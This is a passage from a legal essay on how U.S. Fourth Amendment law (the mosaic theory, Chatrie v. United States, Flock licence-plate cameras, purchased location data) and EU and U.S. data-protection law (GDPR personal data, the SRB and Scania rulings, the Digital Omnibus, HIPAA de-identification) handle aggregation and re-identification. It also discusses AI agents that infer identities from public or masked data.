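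The law professor Christopher Slobogin proposed a statute with specific time limits, such as 20 minutes and 48 hours, and different requirements for different lengths of surveillance. His proposal shows that workable rules are possible, but it also supports Kerr's view that legislatures should write them. A commentator at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called Kerr's objections "quite forceful" but still thought some version of the theory would be necessary, because technology makes it easy to carry out surveillance that used to be too laborious and costly.

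In other work, Gray and Citron, two defenders of the mosaic theory, proposed that courts look at how the police gather information instead of how much they gather in a particular case. Courts would consider what a technology can do, on what scale and at what cost. If it made broad, indiscriminate surveillance possible, any use of it would be a search. Kerr, the theory's best-known critic, later suggested a similar rule for the kinds of records that *Carpenter* protects, under which the police would need a warrant for a single location point, just as they would for a year's worth. Neither rule would require courts to count days of surveillance.

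These rules avoid most of Kerr's puzzles, but they make ordinary police work harder. A detective who wants to know where a phone was for ten minutes during a burglary would need the same warrant as one who wants to reconstruct a suspect's movements over a whole year.

### When the same data reveals more

Counting days also becomes less reliable as analysis improves. In *When Enough is Enough*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin and three colleagues tried to give the mosaic theory a scientific basis. Bellovin explains in a blog post, *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), that they used research on machine learning to ask at what point a mosaic forms. Any such point depends on the software and on what other data it can use. If a new program lets police learn from two days of movements what used to take seven, the threshold should fall to two days, even though the police are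 collecting the same data as before. A ruling that two days of records reveal too little would then be out of date.

Eighteen months of continuous recording from one of Tuggle's cameras is about 13,000 hours. Paying an FBI agent to watch all of it at normal speed would cost roughly $650,000, at the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani used. Software that picks out every visitor and number plate would make the same footage far more useful. EPIC (2021) and other civil liberties groups pointed to the growing power of such video analysis when they urged the Supreme Court to take the case.

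A test based on what people expect has the opposite problem. Once everyone knows that software routinely combines their records, it is harder to claim that nobody expects it, so protection shrinks as surveillance spreads. The *Tuggle* court called this a "perilous circularity", in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Seventh Circuit Again Says Long-Term Pole Camera Surveillance Isn’t Unconstitutional*. Better analysis therefore strengthens the case for calling something a search if judges ask what the data reveals, but weakens it if they ask what would surprise the public. Alito's and Sotomayor's tests each combine elements of both approaches.

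*Carpenter* offers a partial solution. Quoting an earlier case about thermal imaging, Roberts wrote that the Court had to consider "more sophisticated systems that are already in use or in development". Judges can therefore ask what a type of data is likely to reveal with foreseeable tools and require a warrant before the police obtain it. The Fourth Circuit's approach also helps because it treated opening stored images as a search, so the police could not avoid the rule by storing blurred pictures until better software arrived. But as foreseeable tools improve, smaller amounts of data will require a warrant. Eventually one record may be enough, which would make the mosaic theory the kind of all-or-nothing rule that Kerr wanted.

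Such a rule has to specify what it covers, and the police can get around it by analysing other data. If they need a warrant for phone records, they may be able to infer some of the same movements from public photographs and posts. Gray and Citron's test could in principle apply to the software that draws these inferences, since it considers a technology's capability, scale and cost. But the language model that profiles a city's residents can also summarise a burglary report, and a judge could hardly call every use of it a search. The judge would have to regulate what the police do with information they already have, while Fourth Amendment law, as Kerr notes, has traditionally regulated only how they get it.

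## Chatrie v. United States and the data it leaves unprotected

American courts no longer have to count how many days a person's phone location data covers. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) began with a robbery on 20 May 2019, when an armed man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and camera footage indicated that he had approached from beside a church, apparently talking on a mobile phone. The police could find out nothing more about him, so they turned to Google.

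More than 500 million people worldwide had switched on Location History, a Google service that logged their phones' positions about every two minutes, even when the phones weren't in use. Police could get these logs with a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about every phone inside a boundary on a map. Google received its first such warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

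### From 19 phones to three names

The police asked for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union. Their warrant set out three steps:

1. Google supplied location points, without names, for the phones inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. There were 19 users.
2. The police chose nine of them. Google supplied two hours of their location points, including points outside the circle, still without names.
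3. The police chose three, and Google gave their names, email addresses and phone numbers.

Okello Chatrie was one of the three. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it.

The data in the first two steps was "anonymized" only by leaving out names. Three of the nine trails ran to or from homes, a school and a hospital, and a detective could probably have used a land register to name some of these people without Google's help. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a concurrence that the warrant gave no criteria for choosing whom to examine further. The officers had first asked for more data on all 19 people and shortened the list only because Google insisted.

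### A search of any length

On 29 June 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result through different reasoning. Kagan treated the case as a stronger version of *Carpenter*, the 2018 ruling on phone-tower records.

| | *Carpenter* | *Chatrie* |
|---|---|---|
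| Precision | An area of one-eighth to four square miles | About 20 metres, sometimes with the floor of the building |
| Location points per day | 101 | 720 |
| Period the Court ruled on | Seven days | Two hours |
| What creates the record | Carrying a phone that is switched on | Turning on an optional service |

The government mainly argued that two hours of data reveal too little to count. Its lawyers wrote that a single stop at a doctor's office doesn't show why the person went. This argument applies the harmless-fragment assumption to short periods of time. Kagan replied that a single trip can be private, such as one to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that Location History lets officers pick such a place and see who was there.

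But her main answer was that the Fourth Amendment, where it applies, applies regardless of "the quality or quantity of information" that officials obtain. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. A two-hour limit also does little to restrain the police if they can choose the two hours afterward from a record of all of someone's movements.

The government's lawyer conceded that tracking someone into a private home, even for two hours, would probably be a search, but said Chatrie hadn't gone home. Kagan answered that officers can't know in advance where a trail will lead, so whether they are conducting a search can't depend on what they find.

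### What remains of the third-party doctrine

The government also argued that Chatrie had given his location to Google voluntarily, since only about a third of account holders used the service. Kagan questioned how free the choice had been. Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on and warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" unless they did, but the prompt didn't say how often it would record their location. She also argued that nearly everything people do on a phone involves opting in to something, and that if opting in were enough to lose protection, the police could read people's emails too.

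Kagan left the third-party doctrine in place. She relied on two features of location data: it is unusually revealing, and people don't share it in the ordinary sense of wanting the company to see it. She also compared Location History to a personal journal, which users consult and can edit. The law professor Daniel Solove, writing for TeachPrivacy (2026), thinks this reasoning would exempt much of the data companies hold from the doctrine, leaving it very narrow. He also sees a weakness in the reasoning, because bank accounts and telephone calls were already indispensable to daily life in the 1970s, when the Court denied protection to records of both.

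In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito asked what now separates phone locations from bank records, which can reveal someone's donations, psychiatrist and favourite bars. He asked the same about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. The majority gave no answer, and the old bank-records case remains good law. So the Fourth Amendment still doesn't require a warrant for the card payment that suggests a shopper has coeliac disease. In a footnote, Alito wondered which rule covers location data from a payment service such as Apple Pay.

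### What the ruling left for other courts

The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid at each of the three steps. Chatrie argues that the first step was an unlawful general warrant, one that lets officers search without saying whom or what they are looking for. According to Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, he compared it to opening every safe deposit box in a bank because one of them might hold contraband, since Google had to check all 500 million users to find the 19. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has already accepted a similar argument. If Chatrie's argument prevails, it would also threaten warrants for everyone who connected to a phone tower or typed certain words into a search engine.

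Chatrie will probably gain nothing from the decision. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the evidence will almost certainly remain admissible because the officers relied on a warrant in good faith. Alito made the same point more angrily and called the decision an advisory opinion about an obsolete procedure. Google had moved Location History from its servers to users' devices in July 2025, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. But other companies still collect similar data. UNC School of Government gives the example of Starbucks, whose apps record customers' precise locations, and thinks police would now normally need a warrant to get those records.

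Warrants may also be easy to get. Solove cites a study that found judges eventually approved 98% of the warrants they reviewed, with a median review time of three minutes.

### Has the mosaic theory ended?

Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice. If obtaining two hours of data is already a search, courts have little left to add up. Just Security calls the decision a "modest and incremental expansion" of *Carpenter* that removes its time limit, while Justice Alito expected "seismic waves".

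Kagan's objections to a grace period closely resemble Orin Kerr's puzzles about the mosaic theory. If the limit were six hours, she asked, could an officer request data from 6 a.m. to noon and then again from 12.30? For phone locations, she adopted the kind of all-or-nothing rule that Kerr wanted, although he had filed a brief supporting the government. His earlier essay, *Implementing Carpenter*, argued for protecting only records that people create without a meaningful choice, and it is hard to say that users of an optional service lack one. The majority cited his brief for doubts about how often geofence warrants work and on how specific a surveillance warrant should be.

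Judges no longer ask how much phone location data the police obtained, but they still apply the main idea of the mosaic theory by considering what such data could reveal as a whole. That whole is now the database rather than the file that officers compile from it. Kagan protected two hours of location data because the police could reach into a record of everything else. She called this "a virtual panopticon", after a design for a prison in which guards can watch any inmate unseen.

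Kagan's rule does little to help a judge decide whether the Fourth Amendment protects data that no court has classified, because it gives no test for which data is protected. The rule could even reduce protection. If quantity is irrelevant for protected data, a judge may conclude that it is irrelevant for unprotected data too, and that a thousand harmless records therefore deserve no more protection than one. The mosaic theory was an argument against that conclusion.

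### Gorsuch's property view

Gorsuch would decide such cases by asking who owns the data. He called the reasonable-expectation test unworkable and asked why two hours of digital tracking should violate a reasonable expectation of privacy when an officer following the same man for two hours would not. The Fourth Amendment protects people's "papers" and "effects", and he considered Location History an effect, or personal property. Google called it "your" information in its terms and promised to guard it against unauthorised access, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Gorsuch compared the arrangement to handing car keys to a valet, which doesn't give away the car.

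Alito replied that even if Chatrie owned the files, he didn't own the facts in them. Google had used the files to make a spreadsheet showing where he had been, and the police saw only the spreadsheet. Alito argued that if Chatrie had written a private memoir about his crimes, the police could still have asked his proofreader whether he had been at the credit union.

Pacific Legal Foundation's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy* prefers Gorsuch's approach and complains that the majority called the records "his" without letting ownership decide anything. Solove doubts that people have ownership rights in their data. Ownership would also be a poor defence against attribute inference, because a program's guess about someone's health, made from shop records and other people's posts, doesn't belong to that person the way a diary does.

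### Heat, electricity and inference

The main Supreme Court authority on inference is *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana in his Oregon home. Growing it indoors usually requires hot lamps, so the agents pointed a thermal camera at the house from the street and saw that the garage roof and one wall were warmer than the rest. The camera measured only heat on the outside, so the agents had to infer what was happening inside.

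Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices in *Kyllo*, held that this was still a search, rejecting the idea that "inference insulates a search". The Fourth Circuit later quoted that phrase in its ruling on Baltimore's aerial images. Scalia pointed to *United States v. Karo* (1984), in which police had inferred from a radio beeper that a can of ether was inside a house. Justice John Paul Stevens, who had protected Charles Medico's compiled criminal record, dissented. He thought police could draw conclusions from heat that had already left the building, since any passer-by might notice snow melting faster on one part of a roof.

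In 2018, the Seventh Circuit applied the same thinking to electricity in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville*. The Illinois city's own electric utility had replaced meters that gave one reading a month with smart meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes, or about 2,900 times a month. Appliances use power in distinctive patterns, so the readings can show when people are at home, when they sleep and which appliances they use. The court held that collecting the readings was a search, but found it reasonable without a warrant because the city was running a power grid, not looking for crimes. It warned that its conclusion might change if the city took readings more often or made them easier for the police to obtain.

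These cases protect people less than the phrase about inference suggests. Both involved the home, where the Fourth Amendment's protection is strongest, and in both, officials first measured something they couldn't ordinarily observe. Neither court held that officials conduct a search merely by drawing conclusions from facts they already have.

### Tyre sensors

Suppose the police installed cheap receivers along a city's roads to log the numbers that tyre sensors broadcast. The easiest case is tracking one car on one journey. *Knotts* lets officers use a radio signal to help them follow a car on public roads, and the police wouldn't be trespassing on the car as the agents in *Jones* did, because the manufacturer installed the transmitter.

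The law is also fairly clear at the other extreme. Some sensors transmit while the car is parked, so a receiver in the street might reveal that a car is in a closed garage. *Karo* and *Kyllo* both suggest that the police need a warrant to find that out.

It is an open question whether they may log every passing car for months. Such a network would reveal past movements and record people whom nobody suspects, which were two of Kagan's reasons for protecting phone records. Drivers also have less choice than Google's users did, because they can't switch the sensors off. And Kagan wrote that *Knotts* covered only rudimentary technology. But she also stressed that the surveillance in *Knotts* had stayed on public roads, and a roadside receiver can't follow a driver into a clinic. Lawyers could quote her for either side, as they already do about cameras that read number plates.

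### Licence-plate cameras

Flock Safety owns the largest American network of license plate cameras. An advocacy group cited in Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground* has counted them in more than 5,000 cities and towns. An officer can type in a plate and see where cameras have recorded it, often in other states. In May 2025, Texas authorities searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The county sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death.

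Judges agree that an officer may read the plate on a passing car, but they disagree about searching a database of plate records. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld the plate-reader programme in Norfolk, Virginia, ruling that it wasn't a search. *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment* (Parsi, 2026) criticises that ruling. The case went to the Fourth Circuit, which had ruled against Baltimore's aerial surveillance programme and split seven to seven over Chatrie. *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (WV MetroNews, 2026) noted in July that the appeals judges will have guidance from the Supreme Court that the Norfolk judge lacked.

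Trial judges who have ruled since then still disagree. In September, one ruled that using Flock cameras was not a search, according to Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026). In October, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a deputy's search of the Flock database. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the deputy looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plate and received a month of data, with more than fifty sightings in several states. Hill called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance". She also thought the case showed why courts may need to reconsider older precedents as technology advances, according to *Judge rules Flock cameras violate the Fourth Amendment* (Rowe, 2026).

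In late November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama was not persuaded by Hill's reasoning. He wrote that a camera provides only a "snapshot" of a car on a public road, and that courts "may not speculate about what the future may hold" for Flock's technology. His first point has some support, since fifty sightings a month is fewer than two a day, while Location History would have produced about 21,600 points in the same time. His refusal to look ahead is harder to defend, because the Supreme Court told judges in *Carpenter* to take foreseeable technology into account. And each sighting in the database already includes the plate number, so nobody has to work out which sightings belong to the same car.

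Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* (2026) argues that *Chatrie* strengthens the company's position, because its cameras make separate observations of vehicles in public and don't follow people everywhere. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, thinks recent federal and state rulings indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) also counts the rulings but considers the challenges unlikely to succeed. These rulings come from trial judges, who don't bind one another, so the Fourth Circuit's decision will matter more than the number of rulings on each side.

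The all-or-nothing rule makes the choice harder. If plate records are protected like phone locations, an officer needs a warrant, or an emergency, to check whether a stolen car passed one camera last night. If they are unprotected, the Oklahoma deputy could have looked up a year of sightings without any reason. A judge who dislikes both results will be tempted to return to the mosaic theory and ask how many sightings there were and over how long. Hill's mention of a month and fifty sightings suggests that judges still find those facts persuasive.

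### Location data for sale

Police conduct a search when they order a company to hand over someone's phone locations. It is unsettled whether they also conduct one when they buy the same data from a broker, and Just Security says *Chatrie* "tells us nothing" about it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, believe the ruling could restrict such purchases, according to *Flock off*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece.

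Kagan's wording leaves open whether police intrude on privacy when they buy location data. Her introduction says they intrude when they "demand" the information, which wouldn't cover a purchase, but her conclusion says "access", which would. Her reasons mostly favour the reading that covers purchases. Location data from a weather app can reveal the same clinic visits and home address whether an agency buys it or obtains it by court order. People who check the forecast don't mean to share a record of their movements, and Kagan refused to treat opting in as decisive.

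Agencies that buy data can argue that the Fourth Amendment restricts the government and not brokers. A broker who sells data to any buyer isn't acting on the government's orders, and it is awkward to say that society expects the police alone not to buy what advertisers can. This defence depends on companies having already harmed people's privacy by selling their data. It gets stronger as more companies do so, which means the people with the least privacy from companies would also have the least from the state.

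Gorsuch's approach might not help either, because he relied on Google's contractual promise to guard Chatrie's information, and an app's terms may allow it to sell locations to anyone. The user's constitutional rights would then depend on terms that hardly anyone reads. The lack of names in the data is a weaker defence for the agencies, because the data from the first two steps in *Chatrie* had no names either, and that made no difference to the majority.

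### An agent that reads public posts

Suppose an officer asks an AI agent to read everything an anonymous critic of the mayor has posted and name the writer. Reading the posts isn't a search, because the Court held in *Katz* that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public. Kagan's reasons for exempting Location History from the third-party doctrine don't apply here, since people who post on a forum do share their words in the ordinary sense and want strangers to read them.

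However, the critic did not knowingly expose a name, or the illness that the agent might infer. A lawyer could argue that the agent's analysis is the search, just as the scan was in *Kyllo*, because it reveals something private that no officer could have learned by ordinary reading. That is the best argument, but the scan gathered new information from a home, while the agent analyzes pages that anyone may open. Kagan's own principle also counts against it. If what is found doesn't determine whether there was a search, reading public posts can't become a search just because the software infers something private from them.

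The mosaic theory would give the critic a better case, because a court could hold that ten years of posts, read together and matched against other sites, reveal what no stranger would realistically have pieced together. Judge Ginsburg reasoned that way about a month of driving. A court that takes *Chatrie* to have ended the theory would have to reject the argument, even if the agent worked out from the critic's photographs and remarks where the critic had been for two hours on a particular evening. The officer would need a warrant to get the same information from the critic's phone records.

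## When a fragment counts as personal data

In Europe, the mayor's anonymous critic would have a stronger case. Unlike the Fourth Amendment, the GDPR applies to companies as well as public bodies, and it protects even information that anyone can read. (The police follow a separate EU directive with the same definition of personal data.) A company that collects and analyses the critic's posts must comply with the GDPR if the critic is identifiable.

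The GDPR's duties depend on that condition. A company that holds data about an identifiable person needs a legal ground for using it, must usually tell the person about it, and often has to delete it on request. A large company that breaks the main rules can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The GDPR imposes no duties on a company for holding anonymous data, so the company may keep it indefinitely, sell it or publish it.

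### Cost as part of the definition

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as information "relating to" an identifiable person. Someone can be identifiable directly or indirectly, for instance through a number, a location or a combination of physical and social characteristics. A weak identifier, one that fits many people, can therefore still be personal data.

Recital 26, part of the GDPR's preamble, limits this. The holder has to consider all the means that it or another person is "reasonably likely" to use to identify someone, given the cost, time, available technology and technological developments. The European definition therefore includes the second premise of the harmless-fragment assumption, that combining fragments costs too much.

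Data can become personal without changing, as identifying people gets easier. Suppose a company stored 1,000 interview transcripts in 2020 after removing the names. At the time, identifying one speaker might have taken an investigator several hours, with no certainty of success, and a court could have considered the transcripts anonymous. AI agents can now attempt the same task for a few dollars, and they have succeeded even on text with the names masked. Storing data counts as processing under the GDPR, so the company has to judge the old transcripts by current technology. It may now have the full set of legal duties that apply to personal data, even if it hasn't opened the files since 2020.

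The GDPR doesn't specify how likely re-identification must be for data to count as personal. Wen and Li's agents matched 3.4% of Anthropic's interviews to a name. Even if a company considered that risk small, it couldn't tell in advance which speakers an agent would identify. It would have to treat every transcript as personal data or run the attack itself, which would mean re-identifying people to see whether they can be identified. Article 11 makes the first option less burdensome, because a company that doesn't need to identify people doesn't have to do so just to comply with the GDPR.

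### Breyer, Scania and SRB

Patrick Breyer, a German politician and privacy campaigner, sued because federal government websites logged visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that direct internet traffic to a device. His address was dynamic, meaning it changed with each new connection, and only his internet provider knew which customer was using it at a given time. In 2016, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that such an address is personal data for a website's operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor. According to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-582/14 Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), an operator in Germany could apparently go to the authorities after a cyberattack, and they could get the name from the provider.

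In the passage quoted in SCL's *Breyer*, the Court also said that identification is too remote to count if the law prohibits it or if it would take "a disproportionate effort in terms of time, cost and man-power". Language models can reduce all three, but they do not change a legal prohibition.

The second case was about vehicle identification numbers, which manufacturers assign to every vehicle. A German association of parts wholesalers wanted the truck maker Scania to supply a list of these numbers so that its members could look up which parts fit which truck. In *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU accepted that such a number is not personal in itself, but becomes personal "as regards someone who reasonably has means" of linking it to a particular person. Vehicle registration certificates show the number next to the holder's name and address, so anyone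 who sees the certificate can make the link.

The Court left it to a German court to decide whether the wholesalers had such means. If they did, the numbers of privately owned vehicles would be personal data for them and also, "indirectly", for Scania when it supplied the list. Even then, Scania had to supply the list, because another EU law required it to, and that duty provided the legal ground. Rossello (2024), in *C-319/22 Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel eV v. Scania*, calls the Court's wording the "indirect personal data" riddle. A number that is harmless in Scania's own database could become personal because of what the recipient can do with it.

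The most important of the three cases is *EDPS v SRB*, from September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handled the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on a preliminary decision about compensation. It pseudonymised 1,104 of their comments, replacing each name with a random code, and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte. The SRB kept the list that linked codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data. The SRB replied that Deloitte had not received any personal data.

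The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person". If a recipient can't identify the people behind the codes, the data may be anonymous for that recipient but personal for the sender. But the duty to inform people arises when the sender collects their data, so it depends on whether the sender can identify them. The SRB, which sent the data, therefore couldn't rely on the recipient Deloitte's inability to identify anyone. The Court sent the case back to a lower court.

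*The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025) calls this a Pyrrhic victory for the regulators, who won the appeal but lost their argument that coded data is always personal if somebody has the key. In Chiara's reading, a recipient can treat coded data as non-personal only if it can't undo the sender's safeguards, can't identify people in some other way, and doesn't pass the data to anyone who can.

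The condition about other ways of identifying people may be the hardest to meet. Shareholders wrote the comments in their own words, and one might have mentioned a local branch, a lawsuit or the year they bought their shares. The SRB had filtered the comments and merged duplicates, which made such clues less useful. Still, Deloitte would have needed staff to follow up the clues in 2019, whereas an AI agent could now try to do so for every comment. The comments may have been anonymous for Deloitte when they arrived and have since become personal data, even if the SRB never revealed any codes.

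### What regulators count as a means

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). In the draft, the EDPB accepts that data may be anonymous for one holder and not for another. The guidelines would replace a 2014 opinion, and the EDPB invited comments until 30 October.

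The draft defines "means" broadly. The Austrian legal site eh.at lists examples such as using search engines and social media, buying more data and instructing a specialist to identify people. Lewis Silkin's *Schrodingers data* (2026) explains that if a company could hire someone to do this, it must count that among its own means. It would be hard to argue that AI agents are different, since using one is usually easier than hiring a specialist. Companies must also consider chains of means involving several parties and foreseeable technology. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) discusses this point too.

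Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) summarises three criteria for anonymous data. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about the person from it. The third criterion requires more than hiding names. A k-anonymous table of eight people who all have the same illness would meet the first criterion but not the third.

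Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026) advises companies to reassess anonymised data periodically because AI may make re-identification easier. Reassessment comes too late for data that a company has already published.

In guidance published in March 2025, the UK's Information Commissioner told organisations to test whether someone could be identified from data by imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone and can use the internet, libraries and public records, but has no specialist skills or equipment. Such a person can now have an AI agent do the searching and comparing, so the test has become stricter even though its wording hasn't changed.

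The EDPB had already applied the definition to AI models in a December 2024 opinion. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of getting people's data out of it is insignificant. The developer of a model that can recognise thousands of researchers from memory would struggle to show that the chance is that low.

### One tyre sensor, three holders

Under the cases, the same tyre-sensor number can be personal data for one holder and not for another. A hobbyist might put a receiver in a window and log every sensor that passes. For most of the traffic, the hobbyist would have only numbers and times, with no practical way to find the drivers. But the hobbyist can see which car belongs to the neighbours and which number appears whenever it leaves. That number is therefore personal data for the hobbyist, while most of the others in the log may not be.

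The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities. That exemption probably wouldn't apply here, because in 2014 the Court refused it to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street.

A car maker might record which sensors it fitted to which vehicle. It could then link a sensor number to a vehicle number, and the vehicle number to a customer through a warranty or an app account. For a privately owned car, the sensor number would clearly be personal data for the manufacturer, even if it had never recorded the car's location. The law would therefore cover a list of parts more clearly than the hobbyist's log, which shows when people leave home. This is because the test in Article 4(1) is whether someone can be identified, regardless of how much the data reveals about them.

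Now suppose a firm buys logs from many hobbyists and gives them to an AI agent. One car is parked on the same street every night, at a laboratory on weekdays and near a university on Thursday evenings. The agent could look for a matching person in property records, staff pages and online profiles. Nobody seems to have tested agents on tyre data, so their success rate is unknown, but each step resembles what they have done with forum posts. If the attempt is reasonably likely to work, the log is personal data for the firm. Under *Scania*, it would also be personal data, indirectly, for the hobbyists who supplied it.

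A hobbyist who sells nothing can't be entirely confident that their data isn't personal either, because they could subscribe to the same agent. The cases distinguish holders who have the means to identify people from those who don't, and that difference shrinks when anyone can buy the means for a few dollars. A judge would still have to decide whether the hobbyist is reasonably likely to use them, and can't easily tell that from the price.

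### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed to change the definition as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Chiara gives the full text of the amendment, which has three parts:

1. Information isn't personal for everyone merely because someone else can identify the person.
2. It isn't personal for a given entity if that entity can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use.
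3. It doesn't become personal for that entity merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

The Commission presented this as a summary of recent judgments. The first two parts are close to *SRB*, but the third seems to contradict *Scania*, in which the wholesalers' means of identifying people could make the numbers personal data for the manufacturer too. Under the amendment, the hobbyist could sell the log to the firm with the agent without complying with the GDPR. The firm would have duties once it held the data, but drivers would have no rights against the hobbyist.

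The best argument for the change is that the GDPR's duties make little sense for a holder who can't identify anyone in the data. A university laboratory that receives coded brain scans from a hospital can't give a patient a copy of their scan, because it doesn't know which one is theirs. Chiara calls the GDPR's obligations "rigid" and "non-scalable" and considers them an unnecessary burden in such cases. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) also favours a definition that varies with the holder, but argues that new wording would probably achieve little without institutional reform, since the same regulators would interpret the exemptions narrowly.

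The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes their view that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They thought the negative wording would increase legal uncertainty. They also objected to a related plan to let the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal.

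Advertising shows why the third part worries critics. Many of the companies that receive a phone's location in an advertising auction might truthfully say they can't name the phone's owner, then pass the data on until it reaches a broker who can. The GDPR would still apply to a broker with a list of home addresses, because each company would have to consider the means of identification it was itself likely to use. But the companies that supplied the broker could escape the GDPR for that sale.

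National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, rejected the new definition early on. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the campaign group EDRi, welcomed its removal from a draft compromise in March. By late May, according to Truth on the Market, the governments' text had dropped three of the Commission's four main changes to the GDPR. The governments announced their final negotiating position on 21 October in the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

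That position keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A paper from the Council of the EU describes a proposed Article 29a that would move part of Recital 26 from the preamble into the binding text. The article would also require the EDPB to explain when pseudonymisation can prevent recipients from identifying people.

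Negotiations between the institutions can start only after the European Parliament agrees its own position. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, which noyb analysed in *Ranking* (2026). In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the package as a proposal. The old definition therefore remains in force in December 2026, and companies have to apply it as the Court interpreted it in *SRB*.

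### When ordinary data reveals something sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR adds a stricter rule for especially sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. It forbids processing this data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In *OT* (2022), the Court had to decide whether ordinary facts belong in this category if someone can infer a sensitive fact from them.

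OT ran a publicly funded organisation in Lithuania. An anti-corruption law required people in such posts to declare their private interests, and the state ethics commission published parts of these declarations online. The published parts could include the name of a spouse or partner. A name isn't on the list of sensitive data, but a reader who sees that a man's partner has a man's name can infer his sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing such names counts as processing sensitive data, because a reader can work out sensitive information from them by comparison or deduction.

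Later judgments extended this reasoning. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that visits to certain websites can reveal sensitive information, and that the law protects people even if the information is incorrect. In 2024, the Court decided that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though a customer may be buying them for someone else. It was enough that the medicines were probably for the customer.

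It is hard to see a limit to this reasoning. Buying gluten-free bread can reveal something about a person's health in much the same way as buying medicine. About 1% of people have coeliac disease. If 20% of those who buy a gluten-free loaf every week have it, a weekly buyer is 20 times as likely to have it as the average person. The Court has not said how likely an illness must be for a purchase to count as health data. If 20% were enough, a supermarket would need explicit consent to record these purchases on a loyalty card. Language models make the problem worse, since they can draw some conclusion about politics, religion or health from almost any long series of posts.

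Judges could respond by requiring a strong inference, which would leave weaker ones unprotected until software improved. Or they could treat data as sensitive only when someone tries to infer a sensitive fact from it, which would exempt a supermarket that uses its data only to restock shelves. The second approach would have helped OT less, because the ethics commission wanted to expose conflicts of interest, not anyone's sexuality. An early leaked draft of the Omnibus would have limited the category to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact, but the European Commission left this out of its published proposal.

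### American lists and promises

Each American privacy statute has its own test for which data it covers. The health privacy law HIPAA provides two ways to de-identify patient data so that its privacy rules no longer apply. Under one of them, the Safe Harbor standard, a hospital removes 18 types of identifier from a patient's record. Besides the detailed dates and postcodes discussed earlier, these include names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, fingerprints, full-face photographs and the serial numbers of vehicles and devices. The last type covers any other unique number, characteristic or code.

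The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could identify the patient from what remains. Guidance from the federal health department gives the example of a patient whose occupation is "former president of the State University". But under the same guidance, knowing about research on re-identification does not alone count as actual knowledge. A hospital whose lawyers had read that agents identify people from masked text could still release doctors' notes that satisfied the list.

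Under the other route, expert determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that there is a "very small" risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient by combining the record with other reasonably available information. HIPAA sets no numerical limit for this risk. Since the expert considers what recipients can do, better technology should change the expert's conclusion. HIPAA doesn't require an approval to have an expiry date, though some experts add one voluntarily.

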